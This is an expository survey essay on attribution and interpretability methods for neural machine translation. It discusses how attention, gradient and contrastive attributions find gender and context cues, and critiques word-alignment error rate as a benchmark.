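A model can give a noun the correct gender without using the pronoun, for instance by always making librarians female. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) excludes such cases by pairing WinoMT sentences that differ only in the pronoun and counting a pair as correct only if the model translates both sentences correctly. The percentage of correct pairs, called Minimal Pair Accuracy, was measured for three encoder–decoder models translating into Italian. It was 6% for OPUS-MT, 30% for NLLB-200 and 38% for mBART, although the models chose the correct gender in 43%, 57% and 61% of WinoMT sentences, respectively. In most of the correct pairs, the profession was stereotypically female. All three models produced both "la bibliotecaria" and "il bibliotecario" for "librarian", but none produced "la meccanica" for a female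 mechanic.

For the successful pairs, Manna and colleagues measured the attention from the profession to the pronoun in each encoder head. The sentences average about 13 words, so an equal share would be 1/13, or 0.08. The researchers looked for heads well above that. OPUS-MT had one, in the second layer, and NLLB-200 and mBART had at least two each, in deeper layers. Cross-attention showed no notable pattern, as one would expect if the encoder had already mixed the pronoun's gender into the profession's vector.

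A few heads attended strongly to feminine pronouns, while attention to masculine pronouns was weaker and more scattered, especially in OPUS-MT and mBART. In NLLB-200, some heads responded more to feminine pronouns and others to masculine ones. Manna and colleagues warn that stereotypes may contribute to these differences. Most successful pairs involve stereotypically female professions, so "she" usually fits the stereotype and "he" usually contradicts it.

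The profession usually comes before the pronoun, so in a decoder-only model the profession's vector can't contain the pronoun's gender. The model has to get the gender from the pronoun later, while it writes the translation. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three related 7-billion-parameter models: Llama 2, TowerBase (Llama 2 with further training that included translated texts) and TowerInstruct (TowerBase tuned to follow translation instructions). These models date from 2023 and 2024, so current systems may have different error rates.

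They measured the attention to "she" or "her" as the model wrote the Italian noun and its article, using 195 successful pairs per model. Two heads in layer 15 of 32 stood out. One gave the pronoun an average weight of 0.11 in Llama 2, 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct, and the other's average weight rose from 0.12 to 0.16. When the models translated the second profession, which the pronoun did not refer to, the same heads gave the pronoun at most 0.04, so they don't simply attend to any pronoun in the sentence.

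However, accuracy did not rise with attention. From Llama 2 to TowerBase, attention to the pronoun rose by about half in the first head, while Minimal Pair Accuracy fell slightly, from 13.1% to 12.3%. Accuracy rose to 36.7% only in TowerInstruct, where attention hardly changed. Manna and colleagues suggest that the further training taught the model to find the cue and the instruction tuning taught it to use it. This is plausible but unproven, since they measured attention only in successful pairs and, as they acknowledge, attention weights are correlational evidence. Their claim that masculine pronouns receive less attention in these models is even less well supported, because it rests on a preliminary inspection for which they give no figures, and they then analysed only feminine pronouns.

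There is some evidence from an attribution method proper for a larger decoder-only model, Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) had the model label each English sentence as gendered or neutral before translating it. They applied AttnLRP, which passes relevance scores backwards from the output through the network. When the source specified a gender, "he", "she" and "her" were often among the ten tokens that contributed most to the label. But when they analysed the translation, they left out the source words, which always scored highest, because they wanted to compare parts of the prompt. They also computed attributions for the whole translation at once, which they warn may dilute effects specific to gender. Their results therefore show that AttnLRP can find a pronoun when the model classifies a sentence, but not whether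 it can do so when the model chooses between "la meccanica" and "il meccanico".

### Did the method miss "he", or did the model not need it?

A low score on "he" can mean that the method missed a cue the model used, or that the model would have written the masculine form without "he", so there was little to find. The second explanation has good support as a general tendency. Manna and colleagues tested decoder-only models on WinoMT with the pronouns replaced by "they". Llama 2 and TowerBase used the masculine in about 85% of the cases where a gender could be identified, and TowerInstruct did in 75%.

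Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, studied an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, that predicts the next word of an English text. Their method divides the score of "he" or "she" into contributions from the words in the sentence and a contribution from the network's bias terms, the constants it adds whatever the input. They found that the masculine is a default built into the network's weights, while gender information from the words matters mainly for the feminine. Most attribution methods don't list the contribution of such constants separately, so a preference for "he" that comes from them is missing from the attribution map or, with integrated gradients, is part of the baseline's score.

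Yet a strong default does not by itself make "he" unimportant. Suppose the log-odds of a masculine form are the sum of a default and a contribution from the pronoun:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{masculine})}{p(\text{feminine})}=b+c$$

Suppose $b$ is 1.73, which gives the masculine a probability of 85% when the pronoun is "they" and $c$ is 0. Suppose also that "he" adds 2.5 to the log-odds and "she" subtracts 2.5, so the model uses both equally strongly. The probability of the masculine is then 99% with "he" and 32% with "she". "He" changes the probability by 14 percentage points and "she" changes it by 53, almost four times as much. A contrastive method can measure the change in log-odds instead, which is the same size for both. A low score on "he" may therefore only reflect that the probability had little room to rise. With only two options, turning each map into shares removes this effect, as it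 does for saturated gradients.

To tell the two readings apart for a particular sentence, one needs its translation with "he", with "she" and with "they":

| With "they" | With "he" | With "she" | A low score on "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | Masculine | Feminine | Probably correct, since the model did not need "he" |
| Feminine | Masculine | Feminine | A miss, since "he" changed the form |
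| Masculine | Masculine | Masculine | Probably correct, since neither pronoun changed the form |

The word "probably" is necessary because a default gender and a pronoun can be redundant, like the two cues in the sentence about fishing. Replacing the pronoun with "they" can also add information, since a model may take "they" to refer to both people.

Attanasio and colleagues did not compare the three versions of a sentence, so each low score on "he" may be a miss or a correct report. The successful pairs in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* show that the model did not ignore both pronouns, because changing the pronoun changed the translation. But they don't show which pronoun made the difference. If the model makes a profession masculine by default, "she" made the difference, and weak attention to "he" is unsurprising. For "librarian", the default may well be feminine, in which case "he"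 made the difference. Most successful pairs involve professions like this, which makes the weak attention to "he" harder to explain by a masculine default.

The sentences with "they" in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* supply the missing third version. This version could rule out one reading or the other for each sentence, but Manna and colleagues report only the overall percentages and don't combine them with the attention scores. In Hackenbuchner and colleagues' sentences, no word settles the gender, so we can't use them to test whether attributions miss a cue. Their contrastive scores rule out only a simpler explanation, that a word scored high because it helped the model choose the noun rather than its gender.

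A study of speech translation has a more complete design. In "I have become a student", the English words don't reveal the speaker's gender but the voice may, and Italian needs "diventato" or "diventata" for "become". Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, first measured which gender the decoder preferred without any information from the recording, by replacing the encoder's output with zeros. It strongly preferred the masculine. They then computed contrastive attributions over the recording and masked the highest-scoring 1% to 20% of it. This switched the predicted gender in 37% to 47% of the examples, depending on the model and language, and they analysed only those. In the more accurate of the two types of model they studied, the attributions pointed to first-person pronouns such as "I", from which the model took information about the speaker's voice. Here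 an attribution method clearly found a word other than the aligned one, and the masking gives evidence that the model relied on what the method found.

It is unclear why some examples did not switch. The method may have missed the part of the recording that mattered, or the model may have relied on its default gender. If the model defaults to the masculine when masking removes the voice, feminine forms will switch but masculine ones will not. A test that requires a switch would then confirm attributions mainly for feminine forms, even if the attributions for masculine forms were accurate.

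## When the cue is in another sentence, do attributions find it?

In WinoMT, a pronoun reveals the gender of a noun. When the pronoun is the difficult word, its translation depends on the noun, which is often in an earlier sentence. German pronouns agree with the grammatical gender of the noun they refer to, so the aligned word "It" is compatible with "Sie", "Er" and "Es". In "She picked up the cup. It was broken.", "It" becomes "Sie" if the translation calls the cup "die Tasse" (feminine) and "Er" if it calls it "der Becher" (masculine). If she had picked up a glass, "das Glas" (neuter), the pronoun would be "Es".

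The English word "cup" doesn't determine the pronoun either, since both German nouns are good translations of it. The pronoun depends on which noun the German text has already used, so if the model has access to its earlier output, the best cue is in the target prefix.

General quality scores hardly register a single wrong pronoun, so researchers use contrastive test sets. ContraPro contains about 12,000 English–German examples from film subtitles, with the preceding sentences and automatic labels for the antecedents. The model doesn't translate anything. It computes a probability for three versions of the German sentence that differ only in the pronoun:

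$$p(y_{\text{er}}\mid x,C),\qquad p(y_{\text{sie}}\mid x,C),\qquad p(y_{\text{es}}\mid x,C)$$

Here $x$ is the English sentence and $C$ is the preceding sentences. The model gets a point if the correct version has the highest probability, so random guessing would score 33.3%. A similar French set has 14,000 examples with two options each, so guessing would score 50%.

A good contrastive score doesn't guarantee that the model would write the right pronoun by itself. So Mohammed and Niculae also let models translate freely and checked for the correct pronoun, although this check misses any that appear in an unexpected place.

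### The words that translators use

In *Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?*, Yin, Fernandes and colleagues (2021) asked 20 professional translators to pick one of two French versions of each sentence and highlight the words that helped them choose the pronoun. The resulting dataset, SCAT, contains 14,000 examples.

Without any preceding sentences, the translators chose correctly in 78% of the examples. Accuracy rose to 91% with the previous English sentence, 93% with the previous French sentence, and 96% with five previous sentences in each language. The presence of the antecedent mattered more than the amount of text, with accuracy at 96% when it was present and 75% when it was not. About three quarters of the antecedents that translators highlighted were in the French text, as one would expect from the example of the cup.

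Translators, however, got 89% of ambiguous words such as "bank" right from the sentence alone, and seeing the preceding sentences made no significant difference. Some of those preceding sentences were misaligned and unrelated to the example, but the translators rarely highlighted anything outside the current sentence. Pronouns are therefore the better test of whether attributions find cues in other sentences.

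The words that translators highlighted are an imperfect standard for judging an attribution map. When Yin and colleagues compared the words that pairs of translators had selected for the same pronouns, the average F1 score was 0.52. (F1 measures the overlap between two selections, and 1 means complete agreement.) A map can't reasonably be expected to agree with a translator much more closely than that. Translators were also told to mark only the most salient words when several would do. If both "Tasse" and an earlier "sie" reveal the gender and a translator marks only "Tasse", a map that highlights "sie" gets no credit for it.

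### Attention to the highlighted words

Yin and colleagues compared the highlighted words with the attention of a Transformer that received five preceding sentences in each language. They summed the attention from the ambiguous pronoun to those words, which amounts to a context share. Uniform attention would give 0.04.

| | Encoder self-attention | Cross-attention | Decoder self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
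| **Ordinary training** | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| **Training towards the highlighted words** | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.31 |

With ordinary training, encoder self-attention agreed well with the translators, while cross-attention gave the highlighted words only about three times as much attention as expected by chance. This fits the pattern for ambiguous nouns, where cross-attention probably understated the cues because the encoder mixes context. But Yin and colleagues measured individual heads and layers, so 0.61 does not describe the encoder as a whole.

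The low value for decoder self-attention is more worrying, because the French antecedent was the cue that translators highlighted most. A reader checking the French words in order of attention weight, highest first, would need to check 13.5 words on average to find a highlighted one, compared with 12.6 under uniform attention.

Low attention to the antecedent could mean either that the model neglected it or that attention failed to show its influence. When Yin and colleagues trained models to attend more to the highlighted words, contrastive accuracy rose by 14.7% in relative terms, and BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose by 0.54 points. In "Have we got her report? Yes, it's in the infirmary already", the ordinary model translated "it" as "elle", while the retrained model wrote "il", which agrees with "rapport" (report). So the ordinary model had probably made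 too little use of the antecedent in some sentences, and low attention to it was partly accurate.

However, the retrained model's attention matches the translators' choices because the training rewarded this, so the match is no evidence that attention weights are good explanations.

### From a changed word to its cue

An attribution method that misses an antecedent is wrong only if the preceding sentences affected the translation. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) presents PECoRe, a procedure that checks for this effect before it attributes anything.

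The model first translates a sentence with its preceding sentences available. The researcher then removes those sentences and forces the model through the same translation again. At each target token, this gives two probability distributions over the vocabulary. One way to compare them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D=\sum_{w}P_{\text{ctx}}(w)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(w)}{P_{\text{no-ctx}}(w)}$$

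Suppose the model gives "Sie", "Er" and "Es" probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 with the sentence about the cup, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 without it. The divergence is then 0.86, using natural logarithms. The divergence for "kaputt" (broken) would probably be close to zero. PECoRe labels a token as context-sensitive if its divergence is well above the average for the sentence.

It then attributes the change at each context-sensitive token to individual words in the preceding sentences. For a context word with embedding $e_c$, the score is the length of the gradient of the divergence:

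$$a_c=\left\lVert\frac{\partial D}{\partial e_c}\right\rVert_2$$

PECoRe counts words with unusually high scores as cues. It is a form of contrastive attribution, but it contrasts the model's output with and without context rather than two particular words. Both runs use the same target prefix, so PECoRe can miss the context's influence on an earlier word, such as the article before a noun.

Sarti and colleagues tested PECoRe on three encoder–decoder models they had trained to use up to four preceding sentences. Their first test set, SCAT+, contains 250 examples from SCAT with a cue in the preceding text. They selected the examples by hand because the original labels had errors, such as marking the "it" inside "hit" as a pronoun. They also annotated 400 examples from DiscEval-MT, which tests pronouns and word choice. In one pair, the "bow" in "Hand me that bow" should be translated as "arc"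 (a weapon) after a sentence about shooting and as "ruban" (a ribbon) after one about wrapping.

The largest bilingual model, OpusMT Large, relied on context to very different degrees in these tests:

| | Correct with context | Correct only with context |
|---|---|---|
| **SCAT+, pronouns** | 83% | 58% |
| **DiscEval-MT, pronouns** | 68% | 31% |
| **DiscEval-MT, word choice** | 38% | 10% |

The second column is the direct evidence of reliance on context. Context led to the correct translation in only a tenth of the word-choice examples, so an attribution method that failed to find the cue in the rest would often have been right.

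KL divergence detected context-sensitive tokens as well as or better than measures that use only the probability of the chosen word. The total share of gradient attribution that fell on the preceding sentences did poorly, which is evidence against using that share to judge how much a model relies on context.

Contrastive gradients were the most robust of the methods tested for finding cues, though their agreement with human annotations varied a lot between examples. Sarti and colleagues also tried attention averaged over all heads, and the single head that agreed best with human annotations on each dataset. Choosing that head requires annotations in advance, so this isn't practical. The single head's results also fell the most when the researchers replaced human labels of context-sensitive tokens with those from PECoRe. All methods found cues more easily when the model received only English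 context than when it also received French context. Sarti and colleagues connect this with models' difficulty with long contexts. Another possible reason is that the two languages supply redundant cues, which can divide the attribution.

They scored the methods on all examples, including those where context made no difference. They report similar trends for the context-dependent examples, so including the others probably didn't change how the methods ranked.

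### Plausible cues and actual causes

Agreement with human annotations measures plausibility, but a model may be wrong in ways no translator would think of. Sarti and colleagues found several such cases when they applied PECoRe to unannotated Wikipedia passages.

In one passage, a mob of market women forces a king and Madam Elizabeth back to Paris, and the next sentence calls the two royals "they". French uses the masculine "ils" for a mixed group, but OpusMT Large wrote the feminine "elles". PECoRe traced "elles" to the French phrase for the mob of market women. In another passage, mBART-50 translated a sports score of "26-00" as "26:00", and PECoRe traced this to the time "10:00" in the previous sentence. The same model translated "reindeer" as "renards" (foxes), seemingly because it had made that mistake in the previous sentence and repeated it for consistency.

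A translator asked to mark the cue for "they" would mark the king and Madam Elizabeth, not the market women. PECoRe's attribution would therefore count as wrong in a plausibility test, although it convincingly explains the error.

Without the preceding sentence, the model wrote "ils", so something in that sentence caused the error, but it may not have been the mention of market women. To test this, one could change them to market traders, using a masculine noun in French, and see whether "ils" returns. PECoRe establishes that the model relied on the context as a whole, but it still uses the gradient to select individual words.

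### Antecedents in language models

Mohammed and Niculae changed the antecedents themselves. They tested nine language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, giving each model five preceding English sentences with their translations. They then replaced the antecedents with random words of the same part of speech but a different gender. These are the percentages of correct pronouns in free translation for the five models whose attributions they also examined:

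| | German, original antecedent | German, changed antecedent | French, original antecedent | French, changed antecedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EuroLLM 9B** | 29.6 | 21.8 | 36.7 | 25.4 |
| **TowerInstruct 7B** | 30.7 | 27.1 | 39.5 | 29.3 |
| **TowerBase 7B** | 28.9 | 25.1 | 36.3 | 26.7 |
| **ALMA 7B** | 30.6 | 25.6 | 29.7 | 22.7 |
| **Llama 2 7B** | 26.1 | 22.1 | 34.0 | 24.8 |

Every model did worse after the change, so the antecedents had some influence. But the models kept most of their correct answers, while a model that took the pronoun's gender only from the antecedent would have lost nearly all of them. The models may have used a default gender, or other words in the context, such as an earlier pronoun, may still have revealed the original gender.

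Mohammed and Niculae computed attributions on 2,000 examples, each with two preceding sentence pairs, and forced each model's translation up to the pronoun. They used both erasure and ALTI-Logit because explanation methods often disagree. ALTI-Logit is a later version of ALTI that, unlike ALTI+, can trace contributions to the score of one particular output word.

With both methods, the antecedents received the smallest share in EuroLLM and TowerInstruct, the two best translators of the five, though the context as a whole received the largest share in TowerInstruct. Mohammed and Niculae conclude that language models need training to focus on the relevant parts of the context. They add that the differences between models were not striking, unlike the wide gap between the whole context and the antecedents in their earlier encoder–decoder model.

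The accuracy figures suggest another reading, that the attribution methods may have missed some of the antecedents' influence. EuroLLM had one of the lowest shares on the antecedents, yet it lost more correct pronouns than any of the other four models when the antecedents changed, in both German (7.8 points) and French (11.3 points). If its low share meant that it used antecedents less, it should have lost fewer. This is only a hint, since the two experiments used different amounts of context and the accuracy differences between models are small. Shares are also hard to compare between models whose prompts or tokens differ, and TowerInstruct's prompt included extra instructions. Settling the matter would require changing the antecedent in each example and comparing the effect with that example's attribution.

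### Position in the prompt

A cue in an earlier sentence may also get a high or low score because of its position. In *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024) found a strong position effect with ALTI. The context in their prompts was five example sentences with their translations, which show the model what to do, rather than the preceding text of a document. They studied Llama 2 and three models derived from it, all with about 7 billion parameters, translating between English and German or Russian.

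The researchers summed the contributions of the tokens in each part of the prompt, then averaged each sum over the words of the translation. The source side of each example contributed more than its translation, in both translation directions. Earlier examples contributed more than later ones. In the two models without training on parallel texts, the first example contributed most in over 95% of cases, compared with the 20% expected if order made no difference. The examples were in random order, so the first was not usually the most relevant.

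In a follow-up test, the fifth example was the test sentence itself with its correct translation, so the model only had to copy that translation. The advantage of the earlier examples shrank, especially in the models trained on parallel texts, but in the other models the first example still ranked highest far more often than chance.

Zaranis and colleagues suggest that the first example tells the model which languages to use and what format to follow. But ALTI may favour early positions, as attention rollout can in decoder-only models. Zaranis and colleagues found that a task description placed before the examples contributed very little, which they offer as evidence against a purely positional effect. This is not conclusive, because they added up the contributions of all tokens in each part, and the description may have scored low because it was only one short line. Removing the first example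 and measuring the change in the translation would be a better test.

In a test on pronouns, a method that favours early text could make a model look better at using distant antecedents than it is.

A low contribution can still be informative when other evidence supports it. In one case, Tower, one of the models trained on parallel texts, exactly copied the translation of the first example instead of translating its input. The map showed the input sentence contributing only about a quarter as much as the first example, and the copying confirms that Tower made little use of the input.

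### Attention heads that could use the cue

*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) attributed errors to attention heads instead of input words. It studied four small language models (EuroLLM 1.7B and 9B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Gemma 3 1B) translating from English into German, French, Polish and Russian.

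For gender, Maka and colleagues used ContraPro, its French counterpart and ctxPro, which also covers formality, auxiliaries and inflection. Formality is the choice between words such as French "tu" and "vous". The auxiliary problem arises when English leaves out a verb, as in "I did", and the translation must supply it from an earlier sentence. Inflection concerns Polish and Russian nouns, whose endings depend on a grammatical role that the shortened English sentence doesn't show. ctxPro originally tested whether a freely generated translation contained the expected word. The researchers made it contrastive by swapping in words from other examples, some of which may not fit the grammar.

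To score a head, they started from a loss that compares the probability of the correct word $c$ with that of the most probable wrong word $w_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\max\left(0,\ \max_i p(w_i)-p(c)\right)$$

The loss is zero when the model prefers the correct word, so only errors count. The gradient of the loss with respect to an attention weight, such as the weight from a German pronoun to its antecedent, indicates whether more attention there would reduce the error. Averaging this gradient over the dataset gives a score for each combination of a head and a type of link between words.

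The researchers checked the highest-scoring combinations by forcing the head to put 99% of its attention on the cue and running the contrastive test again. For EuroLLM 1.7B, they did this for all 3,840 combinations on ContraPro to measure how well the gradients had predicted the useful ones. On a scale where 1 means that all the useful combinations rank first, the contrastive loss scored 0.54, while a loss based only on the log-probability of the correct pronoun scored 0.005. Comparing the pronouns was evidently essential here, which is consistent with the case for contrastive attribution.

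Changing a single attention head improved accuracy. With one preceding sentence as context, EuroLLM 1.7B chose the correct pronoun in 83.1% of the ContraPro examples. For four promising combinations of head and word, forcing the head to attend to the word added 2.6 to 3.6 percentage points. Training the head to attend more to the word instead added 1.0 to 2.7 points and hardly affected general translation quality. The model evidently wasn't fully using the information it had.

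For formality and inflection, the interventions had no statistically significant effect. ctxPro doesn't label the cues for these problems, so Maka and colleagues could test only links between the translated word and its English counterpart. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether any head finds the relevant context.

The accuracy of the unmodified models also casts doubt on some earlier figures. EuroLLM 9B scored 95.8% on the French pronoun test. Guessing would score 50%, but Mohammed and Niculae had reported 13.2% for an earlier version of the same model and 94.5% for TowerBase 7B without any context. Their test used only examples with antecedents in preceding sentences, but that can hardly explain a score so far below chance. Differences in prompts or scoring seem more likely. Mohammed and Niculae found the contrastive results surprising and gave more weight to free translation.

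Attention weights were a poor guide to which heads mattered. In EuroLLM 1.7B, the correlation between a head's average attention to a word and the effect of increasing that attention was only 0.05. Some heads gave the relevant words a lot of attention, but reducing it to 1% did not significantly lower accuracy. Maka and colleagues suspect that other heads supply the same information. If so, heads can be redundant, as cues can, and a head may attend strongly to the antecedent without being needed to get the pronoun right.

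The gradient scores also had to be averaged over many sentences. When Maka and colleagues varied the attention of three heads in small steps, the average gradient changed smoothly in one direction, but the gradients for individual examples rose and fell and even changed sign. These gradients were for attention weights, not words, so the result doesn't transfer directly to attribution maps. But a map explains one pronoun in one sentence, so its scores can't be averaged in this way.

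## Does agreement with word alignments show that a method handles context?

Datasets such as SCAT, which mark the cue for a pronoun, are rare. Researchers have more often tested attribution methods for translation against word alignments, which link each word of a translation to the source words it translates. In "Er saß am Ufer des Flusses", a word alignment links "Ufer" to "bank" and "Flusses" to "river". A method does well if its highest scores fall on the links that human annotators drew. But the annotators link "Ufer" only to "bank", so a method can agree with them perfectly and still leave out "river", the word that settled the choice of "Ufer".

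### Alignment error rate

Annotators draw two kinds of links. Sure links belong in any correct alignment, while possible links are optional, for instance because a function word has no exact counterpart. The alignment error rate (AER) compares a set of predicted links $A$ with the sure links $S$ and with $P$, which contains both kinds:

$$\text{AER}=1-\frac{|A\cap S|+|A\cap P|}{|A|+|S|}$$

The rate is 0 for a perfect alignment and rises if the prediction leaves out a sure link or adds one not marked as sure or possible.

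Suppose annotators draw six sure links for the example, one for each German word: He–Er, sat–saß, on–am, bank–Ufer, of–des and river–Flusses. They also mark a possible link from each "the" to "am" or "des". A map that gives all the attribution to the surely aligned words produces exactly the six sure links, so its AER is 1 − 12/12 = 0. A second map also credits "river" for "Ufer". If this counts as a seventh link, the AER is 1 − 12/13, or 7.7%. The second map has the higher error rate, even if the model needed "river" to choose "Ufer".

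In practice, researchers usually keep only the source word with the highest score for each target word. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) did this in an early test of attention on 508 hand-aligned German–English sentence pairs, and several later studies used the same rule and the same sentences. The choice of rule changes the result for the example, even when only the column for "Ufer" varies:

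| Scores for "Ufer" | AER, keeping every word above 0.25 | AER, keeping only the top word |
|---|---|---|
| "bank" 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| "bank" 0.55, "river" 0.45 | 7.7% | 0% |
| "bank" 0.55, "He" 0.45 | 7.7% | 0% |
| "river" 0.55, "bank" 0.45 | 7.7% | 16.7% |

Keeping only the top word removes the penalty for a cue in second place, but a map with 45% on "river" then scores the same as one with nothing there. If the cue comes first, the penalty is larger than before. Crediting the cue never lowers a method's error rate under either rule, and both rules treat extra weight on "river" the same as extra weight on an irrelevant word such as "He".

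The top-word rule is still used with language models. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026), which describes a system that translates speech as the speaker talks, used it to select eight attention heads of a Gemma model for each language pair. In 78 test texts, 81% of these heads' attention went to parts of the prompt other than the source. A head can evidently be selected as a good aligner even when most of its attention goes to text outside the source.

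### Gradients, attention and statistical aligners

In older recurrent networks, attention sometimes came fairly close to manual alignment. One of the two models that Ghader and Monz tested had an alignment error rate of 37%, compared with 31% for a standard alignment program, but their other model had a rate of 60%. Attention in transformers matched manual alignment less closely, and several researchers looked for better ways to extract alignments from these models.

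Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, used input × gradient and added up the components with their signs. They also tried a smoothed version, SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the word embeddings and averages the gradients over 30 noisy copies of the sentence. They forced each model through the human translation so that the manual alignments would apply. These are the error rates for German to English, in percent:

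| | Convolutional network | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attention** | 38.5 | 42.8 | 53.4 |
| **Input × gradient** | 33.1 | 47.5 | 77.7 |
| **Input × gradient, smoothed** | 27.3 | 31.4 | 36.4 |

For comparison, fast-align, a program that learns alignments from the statistics of parallel texts, had an error rate of 28.4%. Smoothed gradients beat it only for the convolutional network. For the Transformer, they were still far better than attention, while plain gradients were much worse. Ding and colleagues concluded that the Transformer's output depends on its input so irregularly that the gradient at a single point is a poor guide. Smoothing the attention weights in the same way usually made them worse, so averaging alone does not explain the improvement.

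The smoothed-gradient maps were also less concentrated than the attention maps. For the Transformer, average entropy was 1.73 for attention and 2.76 for smoothed gradients, although the alignment error rate (AER) was lower for smoothed gradients (36.4%) than for attention (53.4%). The top-scoring word was right more often, but a larger share of the total score went to other words. Some of that share may reflect context the model used and some may be noise, and AER cannot distinguish between them.

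Despite their good results, Ding and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to avoid word alignment as a benchmark for saliency methods. An error can arise because the model hasn't learned the alignment, because the method fails to recover it, or because the correct alignment is ambiguous. They could not separate these causes, so they recommend simpler tasks with a clear right answer, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Their objection is about ambiguity, but even an unambiguous alignment, such as the link from "Ufer" to "bank", leaves out the context word "river".

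Their figure for the Transformer's attention comes from its last layer, but the error rate varies widely between layers. Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, measured it for each layer of a six-layer German–English Transformer. From the first layer to the last, it was 88%, 72%, 57%, 54%, 82% and 94%. No layer beat the 53% error rate of a simple baseline that links words by how often they occur together in the training data, without any translation model. In a Chinese–English model, three layers beat the baseline, but the last was again very poor, at 92%.

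Li and colleagues suggest that the higher layers capture the meaning of phrases and more complex relations than single word pairs. If so, some of the "errors" there could reflect the use of helpful context. They didn't test this, and attention to irrelevant tokens would produce the same error rates.

### Words predicted from the translation so far

Some target words depend more on the preceding target words (the prefix) than on anything in the source, and alignment tests don't account for this. Li and colleagues erased words in the source and the prefix by replacing their embeddings with zeros, then grouped the target words by whether the most influential word was in the source or the prefix. For about 30% of target words, it was in the prefix.

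For German–English, the error rate of erasure was 34% for words that depended mainly on the source and 65% for those that depended mainly on the prefix. The second group is harder in general, since fast-align's error rate also rose from 23% to 38%. But part of the difference comes from asking for a source word when the important word is in the prefix. In "Zheng He is a world famous navigator", translated from Chinese, the article "a" has no counterpart in the source. Erasure linked it to the word for "navigator" when Li and colleagues considered only source words, but the most influential word was "is" when they included the prefix.

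In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) found that 61% of the cross-attention alignment errors in the best layer of a German–English Transformer occurred because the highest weight fell on the final punctuation mark or the end-of-sentence marker. Averaged attention in mBART shows a similar pattern. These tokens carry almost none of the sentence's meaning, so the attention maps look like failures.

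A large weight on the end-of-sentence marker and the punctuation mark lets the decoder skip the source, because one of these tokens has a value vector that is almost zero. Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained the model five times, and this token was usually the end-of-sentence marker, but in one run it was the punctuation mark.

To check this, they added a little noise to the source or prefix embeddings and measured how much the probability of each target word varied. In "ladies and gentlemen", the word "gentlemen" depended heavily on the prefix, and gradients pointed to "ladies", but its cross-attention went mostly to the final tokens. Across the test data, 49% of prepositions and similar words gave these tokens more than half of their attention, compared with 12% of verbs and 7% of numerals. The detailed evidence comes from one sentence, but the pattern across the test data fits the explanation.

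A high weight on the end-of-sentence marker can thus be a wrong alignment and still correctly indicate that the model is relying on the prefix, though not on which word. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà set the weights on the final tokens to zero and took the highest remaining weight, the error rate fell from 47.7% to 39.3%, because the model had often given its next-highest weight to the aligned word. But the corrected map no longer shows that the model largely ignored the source when predicting "gentlemen".

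Weighting attention by vector length deals with the same tokens without deleting them. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) replaces each weight $\alpha$ with $\lVert\alpha f(x)\rVert$, the length of the vector that the token contributes to the attention step. A token with a large weight and a tiny vector then gets a low score. This reduced the error rate in the best layer from 47.7% to 41.4%.

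They obtained even lower error rates by matching attention to a different target word. When the decoder has just produced "a" and is about to produce "student", its early layers attend to German "ein" and its later layers to "Schüler". If the attention at this step counts as the alignment of "a" instead of "student", the error rate in the best layer is 25.0% with vector lengths, which is lower than fast-align's, and 29.8% without.

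But this attention cannot explain why the model wrote "a", because the model computed it after writing the word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà raise the same objection: such an alignment mainly shows how well the decoder can match its latest input to the source. Their own lowest error rate, 22.1%, also came from this setting, compared with 38.5% when they used attention to explain the next word. So the maps that agreed best with human alignments did not explain why the model wrote the aligned words.

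### Reasons to use alignment tests anyway

In the blog post *Major Breakthroughs in... Interpretability in Neural Machine Translation (IV)*, Ferrando (2021) argued that word alignment suits attribution methods well because it measures how important the source words are for translating a target word. This is reasonable for many words. If a model translates "river" as "Fluss", a method that gives the highest score to "sat" is probably wrong, and a test that detects such errors is useful.

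Testing a method against word alignments also takes little work, because the gold alignments already exist and a researcher only has to run the model on a few hundred sentences. Anyone can compare a new method with results going back to 2015. The annotators worked without seeing the maps, so a method can't influence the standard by which it is judged. The tests have exposed serious problems, such as the 77.7% error rate of plain input × gradient in the Transformer and the weight that attention puts on final tokens. A reader who didn't know about those tokens could easily have mistaken their scores for evidence that the model used context.

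Li and colleagues found that translation errors were more common when the alignment was wrong, which is another reason to take alignment errors seriously. They forced their German–English model through the reference translation and checked at each step whether the model's preferred word was correct. It was wrong in 24% of cases when erasure had found the right source word, and in 36% when it had not. This doesn't show that one kind of error causes the other, because a rare word or a free translation could lead to both.

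### What alignments leave out about cues

A method can miss the contextual cue for every ambiguous word in a test set and still have an alignment error rate of zero. The German words "Ufer" (riverbank) and "Bank" (financial institution) are both translations of "bank", so the correct link is the same whichever one the model chooses. Ding and colleagues criticised attention weights because a model computes them before it chooses the next word, so they can't change with the choice. Gradients can differ between the two German words, but the alignment test doesn't measure this difference because the correct link is to "bank" in both cases.

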